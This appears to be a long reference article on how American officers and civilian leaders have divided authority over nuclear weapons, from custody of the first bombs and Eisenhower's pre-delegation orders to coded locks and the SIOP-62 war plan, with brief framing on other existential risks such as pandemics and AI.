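# Senior military leaders and existential threats: how officers and civilians divide responsibility for nuclear weapons, AI and other catastrophic dangers

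## Background: who advises, who decides and who carries out the order

A few dangers could kill a large part of humanity or permanently wreck civilisation. Nuclear war is the oldest man-made one; engineered pandemics and advanced AI that escapes human control are newer. Under the principle of civilian control, elected or appointed civilians formally have the last word on the size and use of armed force. Officers advise these leaders, write the plans, look after the weapons and carry out the orders. A leader with only minutes to decide has to work from what officers have already prepared.

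Most of the public evidence about this division of labour is American, because the American record is the most open. Each case raises four separate questions: what the officers wanted, how they pressed for it, who actually decided, and whether the danger rose or fell as a result. Following proper procedure does not always make the world safer, since officers can lower the danger by overstepping their role or raise it by faithfully obeying orders.

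### Which threats, and whose job they are

In December 2022, Congress added definitions to the U.S. Code that limit "existential risk" to outcomes that would end in human extinction. A separate term, "global catastrophic risk", covers events bad enough to harm or set back civilisation worldwide. The broader phrase "existential-scale threat" covers both, and means a danger that could kill a large part of humanity or permanently wreck civilisation, whether or not anyone survives.

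The looser sense is better for studying governments, because nobody can tell beforehand which catastrophe would stop short of extinction. *How to save the world*, a European Leadership Network handbook (Kinninmont, Miotto and colleagues, 2025), makes the same point. It cites a 2022 estimate, which includes the effect of a nuclear winter on food, that two billion people would die after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan and five billion after one between Russia and the United States.

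The statute's examples are severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and emerging technologies. In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, assessed much the same list, with AI in place of emerging technologies. It found that the overall risk had grown in recent years and would probably keep growing over the next decade. It expected no change in the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes, so the growth must come from dangers that people create or can make worse.

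Several departments share responsibility for catastrophic risks, and the armed forces mostly support other agencies on pandemics, asteroids and climate. Brad Carson and Mike Rogers, two former members of Congress, described the division in a 2022 article for *Breaking Defense*. The health department prepares for pandemics, NASA tracks asteroids and studies how to deflect them, the State Department handles arms control, and the Pentagon is building up expertise on emerging technology. They complained that no one had ever assessed all these risks together. Congress then told the homeland security secretary to coordinate such an assessment with the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency. The two officials must consult mostly civilian bodies, including the departments of health, energy, commerce and the interior. They must also consult two military officers, the chairman of the Joint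 Chiefs of Staff and the general who commands the Army Corps of Engineers.

In nuclear war, by contrast, the armed forces operate the missiles, submarines and bombers, and no civilian agency could take their place. Military AI is closer to the nuclear case than to the pandemic one, because the services decide which systems to field and how far to trust them. The usual demand is for a human in the loop, meaning that a person takes the decisive step in using a weapon. But Rosa Brooks (2025), in *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy*, points out that AI, cyber attacks and bioengineered weapons can give private organisations and even individuals the means of mass coercion. Brooks, a law professor who has worked at the Pentagon, concludes that controlling the military is no longer enough to hold those with such means accountable.

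### The American chain of command

Under the U.S. Code's provisions on combatant commands, orders run from the president to the defence secretary, both civilians, and then to the commander of a combatant command, unless the president directs otherwise. A combatant command is a headquarters that controls forces from several services for one region or one task. One of them, Strategic Command, plans nuclear strikes and would carry them out. It replaced Strategic Air Command in 1992. The first primary duty the statute lists for a combatant commander is to produce plans.

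The Joint Chiefs of Staff, made up of the service heads, a chairman and a vice chairman, give advice and are outside this chain. The chairman outranks every other officer in the armed forces but, under the U.S. Code's chapter on the Joint Chiefs, "may not exercise military command" over any of them. A president can send orders through the chairman, and a defence secretary can ask the chairman to oversee the combatant commands, but neither gives the chairman authority to command. The chairman does have access as principal military adviser to the president, the defence secretary and the National Security Council. Other chiefs who disagree can submit their own opinion, which the chairman must present alongside the official one. They can also take recommendations to Congress if they tell the defence secretary first.

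Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, an arrangement called sole authority. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president needs the agreement of neither the military nor Congress. The Research Service derives this power from the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. *All the King's Weapons* (Federation of American Scientists, 2025) instead traces it largely to policy tradition, which officials first wrote down in a 1948 National Security Council paper. This disagreement affects how hard the arrangement would be to change, because a tradition is easier to alter than the Constitution.

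Specialists call the exercise of this authority nuclear command and control, or NC2. They call the equipment and software that make it possible nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), some estimates put NC3 at 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote in a September 2021 memorandum to Congress that he was in the "chain of communication" for a nuclear launch but not in the chain of command. People outside the system easily miss the distinction. In April 2026 a retired CIA analyst claimed that the chairman had stopped President Trump from accessing the nuclear codes. Nothing has corroborated the claim, as IBTimes UK reported in *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?* (2026), and a chairman has no legal power to block a president's access.

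### Five means of influence

Officers without the final say still have a good deal of influence, and they exert it in five ways.

- They advise. In 1950 General Curtis LeMay, the head of Strategic Air Command, argued that senior officers must be able to act if a surprise Soviet attack destroyed Washington.
- They plan. The case that an aide carries near the president reportedly contains a book of prepared war plans, and a president in a hurry chooses from those.
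- They have custody of weapons, which means physical possession as distinct from authority to use them. In August 1945 American forces were getting ready to drop a third atomic bomb when President Truman learned of it and forbade any further use without his approval, as Kos and Gibbons (2025) recount in *A Sobering Duty*.
- They carry out orders, or refuse to. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, has written that military law binds officers to follow orders that are legal and come from a competent authority.
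- They speak to legislators and the public. General Thomas Power, LeMay's successor, told Congress that he held "conditional authority" to use nuclear weapons.

Planning is the least visible of these and may be the most powerful. By some estimates, a president facing incoming missiles would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and choose. CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues in *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* that in this situation civilian control is at its most absolute on paper but precarious in practice. When one person decides alone, whoever supplies the information and the criteria for choosing has enormous influence.

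### Huntington, Cohen and Feaver

People have long argued about how much influence officers should have. The underlying problem, as the political scientist Peter Feaver put it in *The Civil-Military Problematique* (1996), is that a country wants armed forces strong enough to do anything civilians ask and subordinate enough to do only what civilians authorise.

In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), Samuel Huntington argued that civilians should decide when to fight and for what, while officers, as experts in the "management of violence", should decide how to fight and stay out of politics. He called this objective control and presented it as a bargain in which civilians respect "autonomous military professionalism" and the officer corps, in return, "stands ready to carry out the wishes of any civilian group" that holds legitimate authority (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Democracy at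 Arms*). The sociologist Morris Janowitz replied in 1960 that military decisions are political by nature, and that an officer corps cut off from society might come to serve its own needs.

Huntington's scheme persuaded officers. Peter Feaver and Richard Kohn (2021) report that military schools still teach it as the normal one, in *Civil-Military Relations in the United States*, an article that the National Defense University assigns to new generals and admirals. Civilians seldom share this view. In their experience, the president decides where the line between civilian and military business falls, and it can change from day to day. They want several options and as much time as possible, while officers want a clear decision early, and each side suspects the other of bad faith. Feaver and Kohn say that civilians have the final word. Officers are "the agents, not the principals", and civilians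 have "a right to be wrong", because voters choose them and can remove them. That argument is sound for most wars but weaker for a large nuclear war, because there might be no election afterwards.

*Paradoxes of Professionalism* (Brooks 2020) examines a second weakness of objective control. Huntington wanted officers to keep political considerations out of their analysis as well as their conduct. Brooks's example is General Stanley McChrystal, who pressed President Obama in 2009 for more troops in Afghanistan. Ten years later, McChrystal said that perhaps he should have made do with fewer, but that as a "technician" he had to ask for what his operational objectives required. A nuclear planner who thinks this way can produce a plan that destroys every target on the list without considering whether any president would want it.

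Eliot Cohen thinks civilian leaders should question their generals closely. In *Supreme Command* (2002) he studied Lincoln, Clemenceau, Churchill and Ben-Gurion, and found that none of them set a goal and then left the generals to it. They learned enough detail to ask awkward questions, kept asking them throughout the war, and promoted officers who disagreed with them. Cohen calls this the "unequal dialogue", in which both sides speak bluntly and the civilian's final authority is never in doubt. "It's not about bullying or intimidation," he told a Harvard audience that year, according to The Harvard Crimson (2002). He argues that in Vietnam, President Johnson and Defence Secretary McNamara immersed themselves in the wrong details and never tested the generals' strategy against what was happening in the field, whereas the common view is that politicians meddled too much.

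The value of such questioning depends on who does it. The Claremont Review of Books traces how Cohen's view of the Iraq war changed. In 2003 he judged that Defence Secretary Rumsfeld had won a quick victory by conducting an unequal dialogue with his commanders. Two years later he was dismayed at how little thought either civilians or generals had given to the occupation. The case for scrutiny also extends to peacetime. Risa Brooks argues in *Civil–Military Relations in Democracy* that open disobedience is rare in democracies, so officers' obedience is poor evidence of civilian control. She looks instead at whether civilians routinely examine what the military does, including its peacetime planning.

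Feaver's own theory, set out in *Armed Servants* (2003), does not assume that officers obey by nature. It borrows from economics the relation between a principal, who gives instructions, and an agent, who may or may not follow them. Officers are "working" when they do what civilians want and "shirking" when they do something else. They choose between the two partly by estimating whether civilians will catch and punish them. *Civilian Rumsfeld*, an Ashbrook Center essay, explains that the more burdensome monitoring is, the less closely civilians are likely to watch. The essay also gives Feaver's historical case against Huntington: by many of Huntington's own indicators, American civilians never adopted objective control during the Cold War, yet the United States prevailed.

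Presidents do not always punish officers who shirk. *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment* (Bessner and Lorber, 2012) compares two clear cases. President Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur for insubordination in the Korean War, but President Clinton kept General Colin Powell after Powell successfully resisted his plan to let gay people serve openly. In 2025 President Trump removed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and many other senior officers, which Rosa Brooks calls a sharp break with the past. By Feaver's logic, such dismissals make shirking less likely. They may also make officers slower to report bad news, which a president deciding about nuclear weapons needs early.

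All these sanctions apply only after an officer has acted, so they are little use against one who might start a nuclear war. Civilians have therefore had to build their control into the weapons and procedures.

### Always, never and civilian control

Political leaders have three conflicting aims for nuclear weapons, which Feaver and Geers (2017) call a trilemma in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*. Leaders want the weapons always to work when ordered, even after a surprise attack, and never to go off by accident or without a proper order. These two aims are known as the always/never dilemma. The third aim is far stricter civilian control than leaders ask for with conventional arms. A measure that serves one aim tends to damage another.

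Pre-delegation is permission that a president gives commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances. It helps ensure that the country can always retaliate, even if an enemy kills the president or cuts the lines to Washington. It also costs almost nothing, whereas communications that could survive every conceivable attack would be ruinously expensive, if engineers could build them at all. But pre-delegation weakens the assurance that the weapons will never be used without authorization. A commander who may have to act when all communications are down must already hold everything that a valid launch order requires. Crews further down would therefore be unable to tell a genuine order from a rogue one, and the country would depend on the commander's integrity.

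Feaver and Geers argue both sides of whether pre-delegation also weakens civilian control. The president writes the instructions, decides how strict they are, and can take charge again once communications return. But real control could pass to officers very early in a war, under instructions drafted for situations nobody could properly imagine. Officers and civilians may also want different things, since a commander about to lose his weapons to an incoming strike has a reason to fire them, while a civilian might accept the loss to keep the war from spreading.

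The permissive action link is a coded lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code from higher authority. It serves "never" because a thief or a rogue crew would have a bomb they could not use. But it weakens "always" because a loyal crew can't arm its weapon either if the headquarters that should have sent the code is gone. The lock also conflicts with pre-delegation, since a commander with advance permission still needs the code, and giving it to him removes much of the protection.

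Sole authority supports civilian control directly, by leaving the decision to one elected civilian. It also weakens the "always" requirement, because an enemy who kills that person may prevent the order from being given. The law provides successors, from the vice president and the Speaker of the House down through the cabinet. But Feaver and Geers doubt that more than a handful of them would be ready to manage a nuclear war, and a strike on Washington could kill or isolate most of them at once. Command could instead pass from the defence secretary to the most senior surviving officer, which would put the military in charge on doubtful legal grounds. As communications failed and recovered, several people might also each believe they were acting as president.

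Sole authority also provides no protection against a president's mistake. The "never" requirement rules out only accidental and unauthorised launches. The United States received several false warnings of nuclear attack during the Cold War, and if a president had ordered a launch in response to one, that launch would have been authorised.

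## Custody of the American atomic bomb and advance permission to use it, 1945–1976

American officers held the atomic bomb before anyone had settled who could order its use. On 13 July 1945, three days before the first test, an army general took custody of the plutonium from the Los Alamos scientists and signed a receipt for it. The order for the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki also required the air force to drop more bombs as they became ready. On 10 August General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, reported that the next one would be ready in about a week.

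President Truman halted the atomic bombing that day. General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, wrote on Groves's memorandum that no bomb was to be dropped on Japan without the president's express authority. Truman told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible, according to Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace's diary. The president's sole authority to order a nuclear attack therefore began as a way to restrain a military operation already under way.

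### A civilian commission takes the bombs

Truman's order settled who could use the bomb, but the army still held it. In late 1945 Congress considered a bill that would have let serving officers sit on the board of a new atomic agency and run its daily business. It instead passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave custody of atomic weapons to a commission of five full-time civilians. The act gave officers a liaison committee and one senior post, head of the commission's military division. The president could order the commission to hand over weapons at any time, so custody could change without a new law. The fullest account of what followed is the formerly secret *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy).

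In April 1947 Truman learned that the country had about 13 bombs, none of them assembled, and no team competent to assemble one. Even so, the services soon asked for the weapons back. In November 1947 General Brereton, who chaired the liaison committee, wrote to David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, that the forces needed "actual custody of the completed weapons" to be ready at all times. Lilienthal replied that only the president could change the arrangement. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, objected that the bombs needed constant inspection and testing, and he did not believe that soldiers could learn to see where a design needed improving.

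General Kenneth Nichols, who had taken over the services' joint nuclear weapons organisation from Groves, made the fuller case for military custody in the spring of 1948. He argued that the men who would use a bomb in battle had to have handled and repaired it beforehand. He also wanted a single chain of command from the president down to the units that would fight. He warned that if "a single function is to be controlled by two masters", confusion might leave an essential job undone. That June the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin, and Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe while the atomic bombs stayed in the United States.

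Defence Secretary James Forrestal, a civilian, took the request to Truman on 21 July with the backing of all three services and the Joint Chiefs. Truman refused, and three days later he announced that custody was "the proper function of the civil authorities". He later gave Forrestal several reasons, including the close link between custody and weapons research. Forrestal's diary also records that Truman did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop a bomb.

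Peter Feaver, in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), calls this approach assertive control, because civilians withheld the weapons instead of trusting officers to obey. By 1950 one storage site had 11 civilian commission employees and about 500 military personnel, who guarded, inspected and maintained the bombs. The civilians could not have stopped the soldiers from seizing the bombs, but a law-abiding officer still could not load one until someone outside the chain of command had agreed to release it.

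### How custody passed to the armed forces

In the early bombs, the nuclear core, or capsule, was separate from the rest of the weapon, so the president could give the military one without the other. After the Korean War began in the summer of 1950, Truman let the services store bombs without capsules in Britain, on Guam and aboard aircraft carriers. Crews abroad could then prepare for a strike, but they could not cause a nuclear explosion until capsules arrived by air from the United States.

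Truman released the first nuclear capsules on 6 April 1951, at the request of the Joint Chiefs. Gordon Dean, who had succeeded Lilienthal, expected a say in the decision but found that Truman had already made it. Dean left with only the impression that the president would consult the commission and the State Department before using the bombs. On 11 April Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, the commander in Korea, who had publicly opposed his policy of limiting the war.

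The historian Bruce Cumings has argued that Truman's decisions to transfer the bombs and to dismiss MacArthur were linked, because Truman wanted a commander he could rely on if he chose to use them. MacArthur had sent Washington a list of atomic targets the previous December, so doubts about his reliability were reasonable. The details of the transfer only partly support Cumings's argument. Truman made General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, his personal representative for custody, so MacArthur would not have had custody of the bombs even if he had kept his job. The bombs also did not reach Guam until late June. MacArthur's open defiance was reason enough to dismiss him, and the nuclear motive is plausible but unproven.

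In the same spring the chiefs rejected as "untimely" a proposal to send them enough capsules to match every incomplete bomb overseas. But by December 1951 they were again complaining that divided responsibility harmed readiness. In September 1952 Truman accepted the principle that the armed forces would hold all the weapons abroad and as many at home as readiness required, and the commission would keep the rest.

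President Eisenhower applied that principle on a large scale. In June 1953 he released capsules for bombs on ships and at bases where the United States needed no other country's consent, and in December 1954 he approved spreading weapons across bases at home and abroad. The stockpile grew from about 1,160 weapons in mid-1953 to about 12,300 in mid-1959. The services wanted even more. General James Gavin told a congressional committee in the mid-1950s that the army alone needed 151,000.

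Eisenhower held back only the largest weapons from the military. In 1955 he ruled that any with a yield above 600 kilotons, some forty times that of the Hiroshima bomb, must stay in the commission's custody even on military bases. Civilian custodians moved onto Strategic Air Command bases and navy ships. The chiefs complained that this slowed everything down, and in 1956 the two sides compromised by having the base commander or ship's captain serve as the commission's custodian. Early in 1959 Eisenhower dropped the distinction by yield and transferred every weapon already at the bases, which put about four-fifths of the stockpile in military hands.

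In 1966 the commission itself proposed giving up the remainder. It was spending $293,000 a year on 36 posts at military storage sites and could no longer see what they achieved. President Johnson ordered the final transfer in February 1967.

The officers won this argument because weapons and warning times had changed. With bombs on alert aircraft and warheads fitted to missiles, the time to decide had shrunk from hours to minutes. Spreading the weapons out also made them harder to destroy in a surprise attack, which gave an enemy less reason to try one. But it created more places where an accident, a theft or one commander's misjudgement could cause a nuclear explosion.

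### Advance permission to use the weapons

Even when the military held nuclear weapons, the 1952 policy required the president to authorise any use. Eisenhower began to give that authorisation in advance. His government's 1956 policy (*NSC 5602/1, Basic National Security Policy*, in *The President and the Bomb*) let the president decide what to authorise beforehand. That year he allowed commanders to use nuclear weapons in the air defence of the United States.

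On 22 May 1957 Eisenhower issued broader guidelines. They stayed secret for four decades, until a private research group obtained a censored copy and published it with the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). A draft from that February, described in The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, limited a commander to the size and number of weapons he needed and to necessary military targets, and required him to report to the president at once.

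Officials then spent more than two years turning the guidelines into orders. Later releases by the National Security Archive show that a commander's freedom depended on what the enemy had attacked:

- Against bombers or submarines about to strike the United States, senior commanders could use nuclear weapons without consulting the president, but only in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas.
- If Soviet forces attacked American forces overseas, the commander had to make every effort to consult the president that was consistent with saving his command. If he failed, or had to act at once to avoid a catastrophic defeat, he could use nuclear weapons against the attacking forces. He could not strike Soviet territory unless the United States was also under attack.
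- If Soviet strategic forces attacked the United States and nobody could reach the president, the head of Strategic Air Command had instructions to order an attack on the Soviet Union.

The permission lasted only until the commander could contact the president or a successor. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* adds that the commander was to warn bomber crews that they might have to turn back before reaching their targets.

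The orders were loose in one respect, since they covered a "major assault" on American forces abroad even if the enemy had not used nuclear weapons first. Burr (2001) points out that if Soviet-bloc troops had overrun the Americans in West Germany by conventional means, the European commander could have started the nuclear war himself.

Eisenhower was uneasy about giving commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons, and he worked on the wording of the instructions himself. In June 1958 he remarked that giving such authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out". He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody. That December he insisted that they not pass the authority down, for instance to the general commanding the Seventh Army in Europe, without his specific approval. In November 1959 he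 asked Thomas Gates, the deputy defence secretary, to make sure the commanders all understood the orders the same way. According to Feaver and Geers, up to seven three- and four-star commanders held launch authority between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations.

General Curtis LeMay gave Eisenhower good reason to worry. In 1957 he told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack, he would "knock the shit out of them before they take off the ground". Feaver and Geers, who take the remark from a book by Fred Kaplan, add that LeMay believed he had, in practice, gained the authority to act if Washington was destroyed.

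No declassified order allows a strike on those grounds. The instructions later sent to LeMay's old command, in the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, applied when a nuclear attack on the United States "has in fact occurred", officers had confirmed it by procedures the president had approved, and they could not reach the Joint Chiefs. He was proposing to strike before any attack, on his own reading of the intelligence, while the president was alive and could be reached.

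His boast to the commission shows that a commander could know the president's policy and still plan to follow his own, though it does not prove what he would have done. A written condition cannot stop an officer who already has the weapons and the crews. It is hard to judge how much discretion the orders gave commanders, because censors have removed the operational limits from both the Strategic Air Command text and the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Europe*.

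### Furtherance, 1964–1976

Presidents Kennedy and Johnson kept Eisenhower's arrangement. In March 1964, the Joint Chiefs briefed Johnson on a simplified version, by then code-named Furtherance. Later that year Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, spoke publicly about pre-delegation, and Johnson denied that any such authority existed. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, advised him to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception. Johnson never corrected the record, so Americans voted that November without knowing that generals could start a nuclear war in some circumstances.

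The instructions had a worse flaw than secrecy. According to a record of a meeting on 14 October 1968, described in Burr (2012), *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, commanders were to launch a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. This applied even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and whichever of the two countries was responsible, so a Soviet missile fired by mistake could have led to the destruction of China.

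Defence Secretary Clark Clifford had recommended changes to the instructions, and Johnson's civilian and military advisers supported them unanimously. Under the new version, commanders could make a limited response, directed at the country that had attacked, and would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. Walt Rostow, who had replaced Bundy, said of the old instructions, "This was dangerous." According to notes released by the National Security Archive, General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said he had consulted all the chiefs and commanders, and the other chiefs present agreed in turn. Johnson approved the new version the next day.

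This time the officers supported a limit on their own freedom to act, and the danger fell. Why the change took so long is less clear. Robert McNamara, Clifford's predecessor, had argued for years that nuclear plans should be more flexible, yet he had recommended the 1964 version to Johnson. Burr found no evidence of whether President Nixon kept the revised policy.

Feaver and Geers write that the government reportedly planned in 1976 to withdraw some or all of the advance authority. No public document shows how far the withdrawal went. Unnamed sources said in 1998 that some elements of the authority still existed, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*.

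### Was advance permission worth the risk?

The main argument for pre-delegation is that it makes killing the president pointless, but it deters an enemy only if the enemy at least suspects that the advance orders exist. Feaver and Geers write that some publicity therefore helps to deter an attack, but too much helps the enemy work out how to defeat the system. They also think pre-delegation has a firmer legal basis than letting command pass to the next surviving officer.

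Advance permission is easiest to accept for air defence. Nuclear-tipped missiles have very little time to hit a bomber, and they would explode mainly over the United States or Canada. An unauthorised shot would be terrible for the people below, but far less likely to start a wider war than a strike on Soviet soil. Eisenhower thought advance permission against military targets well away from civilians "a very much less serious matter". He was more troubled by its effect on allies, whose territory was also at risk. John Foster Dulles, his secretary of state, expected the instructions to leak and feared that some allies might try to expel American forces.

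Advance permission to answer a conventional attack in Europe with nuclear weapons is much harder to defend. The president would probably have been alive, and a general whose army was collapsing would have had strong reason to decide that he could not wait for approval. Eisenhower relied on the rule against striking Soviet territory to keep such a war from spreading. That could work only if the Soviet Union also held back, and its leaders said publicly that they rejected the idea of a limited nuclear war.

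The arrangement became more dangerous over time. Feaver and Geers warn that political leaders and officers can come to understand the same doctrine differently, and secrecy makes this more likely because so few people can notice. Johnson approved the Furtherance plan in 1964, for example, and by 1968 none of his advisers would defend it.

The historian Peter Roman has asked why civilians willingly gave up control and accepted greater danger. Most likely, they feared the sudden destruction of Washington more than they feared a disobedient general. That was a sensible judgement in the late 1950s for air defence and for retaliation after a confirmed nuclear attack, because communications might not survive the first strike. It does not justify the European provision or an automatic attack on a country that had done nothing.

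### Coded locks and the officers who disliked them

By 1960 American nuclear bombs were loaded on allied aircraft in Europe. Squadrons that the NATO commander trusted kept two aircraft ready to take off within 15 minutes. NATO's military headquarters defined American custody to mean only that an intruder would need "an act of force" to reach a weapon. Members of the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured the bases late that year and returned alarmed. They doubted that the arrangement was legal and recommended a permissive action link on every weapon in NATO Europe.

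These coded locks did the job once done by the separate capsule, without which a bomb was useless. Newer weapons had the nuclear material sealed inside, so anyone who took one had a complete bomb. With a lock, a president could leave the bomb on the aircraft and keep the code elsewhere.

In April 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks for weapons assigned to allied forces. The President and the Bomb's *Document Library* lists a March 1963 order that gave the project the highest national priority, and a paper from that August on a lock for Minuteman, the Air Force's new long-range missile. In 1965, President Johnson extended the requirement to weapons for American forces in continental Europe. The Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy) wrote that the Pentagon had won the battle for custody but would soon "lose the war for control of nuclear weapons".

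Some commanders resisted the locks for the same reason they had resisted civilian custodians. They feared that a jammed lock or a missing code could leave a loyal crew unable to use its weapons in wartime. Officers who had spent their careers proving themselves reliable could also take a lock as an insult. The Joint Chiefs had already objected in 1961 to proposals that would have barred local commanders from using nuclear weapons, even in self-defence, without explicit authority from the president or someone he had delegated it to.

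The extent of officers' resistance to the locks is disputed. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had set the missiles' unlocking code to eight zeros and left it that way until 1977. The Air Force denied this in 2014. If Blair was right, officers obeyed the order to install the locks but made sure the locks would never stop a launch, an example of what Feaver calls shirking. The navy kept coded locks off its ballistic missile submarines throughout the Cold War, arguing that a submerged boat might lose contact with the shore. A crew acting together could therefore have launched its missiles without a code from anyone.

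## Who writes the American nuclear war plan, from 1960 to 2026

Military planners decide long before a crisis where nuclear weapons would land, how many would be launched together, and which countries they would hit. A coded lock on a weapon does not affect those decisions.

Formally, civilians direct the planners. The president signs employment guidance, which sets out what nuclear weapons are for and what kinds of target the plan must cover. The defence secretary and the Joint Chiefs turn it into more detailed instructions, and officers in Omaha, Nebraska, then choose the aiming points and assign a weapon to each. Much of what matters is decided in Omaha, and few civilians have ever examined the work done there.

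### How Strategic Air Command got the job

Through the 1950s, Strategic Air Command, the navy and the regional commanders each planned their own nuclear strikes, and several might attack the same place. The navy's first missile submarines, due on patrol in late 1960, made the problem urgent. The Air Force wanted one command to run all the long-range weapons. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the navy, fought the idea because he expected that whoever wrote the target list would use it to justify more bombers and missiles.

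In August 1960 Defence Secretary Thomas Gates settled on a compromise, and President Eisenhower approved it. The navy kept its submarines, but a new Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff would write a single plan for every service. The staff worked at Strategic Air Command's headquarters in Omaha under the command's chief, General Thomas Power. By December the Joint Chiefs had approved the staff's first plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan for the 1962 fiscal year, or SIOP-62.

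In 1956 Strategic Air Command produced an "Atomic Weapons Requirements Study for 1959", which listed the targets for a war with the Soviet Union and its allies. The targets included airfields, factories and urban centres, according to TIME's *What You Should Know About That Top-Secret U.S. Nuclear Hit List*. As the study's title suggests, the command used the list to work out how many weapons it needed.

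The number of weapons the planners demanded depended on the number of targets and on the damage requirement, meaning how sure they wanted to be of destroying each target. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) notes that the historian David Rosenberg found evidence that the Omaha staff wanted up to 97 per cent assurance for the first 200 aiming points. If, for example, one weapon has a 70 per cent chance of getting through and destroying its target, two weapons raise the chance to 91 per cent, because the target survives only if both fail, and three raise it to about 97 per cent. For 200 targets, a 90 per cent requirement would take 400 weapons. A 97 per cent requirement would take 600, and the extra 200 weapons would destroy about a dozen more targets.

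No president chose that percentage, though it helped determine the size of the attack as much as any presidential decision did. New spy satellites were about to reveal many more Soviet installations, and under this method every new target was a reason to ask for more weapons.

### What the first plan would have done

When the Joint Chiefs briefed President Kennedy in September 1961, they described *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961) as the "optimum employment" of American nuclear forces against the "Sino-Soviet Bloc". Under the plan, the United States would have sent roughly 3,200 nuclear weapons against just over 1,000 aiming points in the Soviet Union, China and Eastern Europe if all its forces were ready. The plan's variants differed mainly in how much time crews had to prepare. None was designed for a war with the Soviet Union alone, so a president who wanted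 to leave China out would have had to improvise.

Estimates of the dead differ because they count different things:

- Unredacted, the National Security Archive's blog, published an estimate of 108 million dead in the Soviet Union, 104 million in China and 2.3 million in Poland.
- Carl Kaysen, a member of Kennedy's White House staff, wrote that the full attack would kill 54 per cent of the Soviet population. He thought this too low, partly because it covered only the first 72 hours.
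- The Joint Chiefs gave Kennedy a figure of 275 million dead in the Soviet Union and China at once, rising to 325 million within six months. This comes from Daniel Ellsberg, the RAND analyst who drafted the question for the White House, in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017).

Ellsberg's figures rest on his memory of the chiefs' answer, which was still secret in 2011. He also recalled a later reply that raised the total to about 600 million by adding deaths in Eastern Europe and deaths from fallout in allied and neutral countries. None of these estimates includes deaths from famine after a nuclear winter, which scientists did not describe until the 1980s.

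Secrecy protected the plan from questions. Its creators set up a category, Extremely Sensitive Information, to limit who could read the documents. *The Creation of SIOP-62*, the National Security Archive's introduction to the declassified papers, raises the possibility that no civilian official has ever seen the plan itself, only briefings about it.

### Shoup, Kistiakowsky and the other objectors

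Eisenhower sent his science adviser, the chemist George Kistiakowsky, to Omaha in November 1960 to examine the war planning there. Kistiakowsky reported that the damage requirements led to far more destruction than any military purpose called for. The planners counted only blast damage and left out fire and radiation, so they kept adding weapons to targets that a smaller attack would already have ruined.

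In one example from documents the National Security Archive released in 2004, a Soviet city the size of Nagasaki would have been hit with three 80-kiloton bombs, which together had twelve times the explosive power of the bomb of about 20 kilotons that devastated Nagasaki. Navy leaders objected too, and top commanders called the plan a "hazard to ourselves as well as our enemy", since so much fallout would spread beyond the countries under attack. Eisenhower reportedly said that the plan frightened the devil out of him.

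General David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, objected to the plan on moral grounds. John Rubel, a Pentagon official who attended the plan's presentation in Omaha that December, described the scene in *Doomsday Delayed* (2008). Someone asked what would happen if China was not in the war. General Power answered that the planners could leave China out, but he hoped nobody would think of it because it would spoil the plan. When Gates gathered the military leaders the next day, the others praised the plan. Shoup said that a plan to kill so many Chinese when it might not even be their war was not a good plan and not the American way.

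Rubel wrote this nearly half a century later, so the wording is uncertain, but the plan's documents support Shoup's complaint. Shoup lost the argument, and in effect Eisenhower did too. Eisenhower had approved the planning arrangement in August and disliked the result in November, but the plan was still intact when he left office in January. Officers were divided over SIOP-62, but those who objected did not control the staff that wrote it.

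### McNamara finds that options need missiles

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, was appalled when he heard SIOP-62 explained soon after taking office. Others in the administration wanted a smaller plan immediately because of the Berlin crisis. *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), a staff summary written for General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, describes the alternative Kaysen proposed that September. Under his proposal, the United States would make a small surprise attack on the Soviet forces able to reach American territory, instead of the opening attack in SIOP-62.

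Kaysen thought that such a strike might kill fewer than a million Soviet citizens. But it was a plan for striking first, and a president might have been more willing to order it than the full SIOP. Fred Kaplan, a historian of nuclear strategy, has written that the plan horrified Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen. Every later attempt to give presidents smaller options has raised the same problem, since an option that kills fewer people is also easier to choose.

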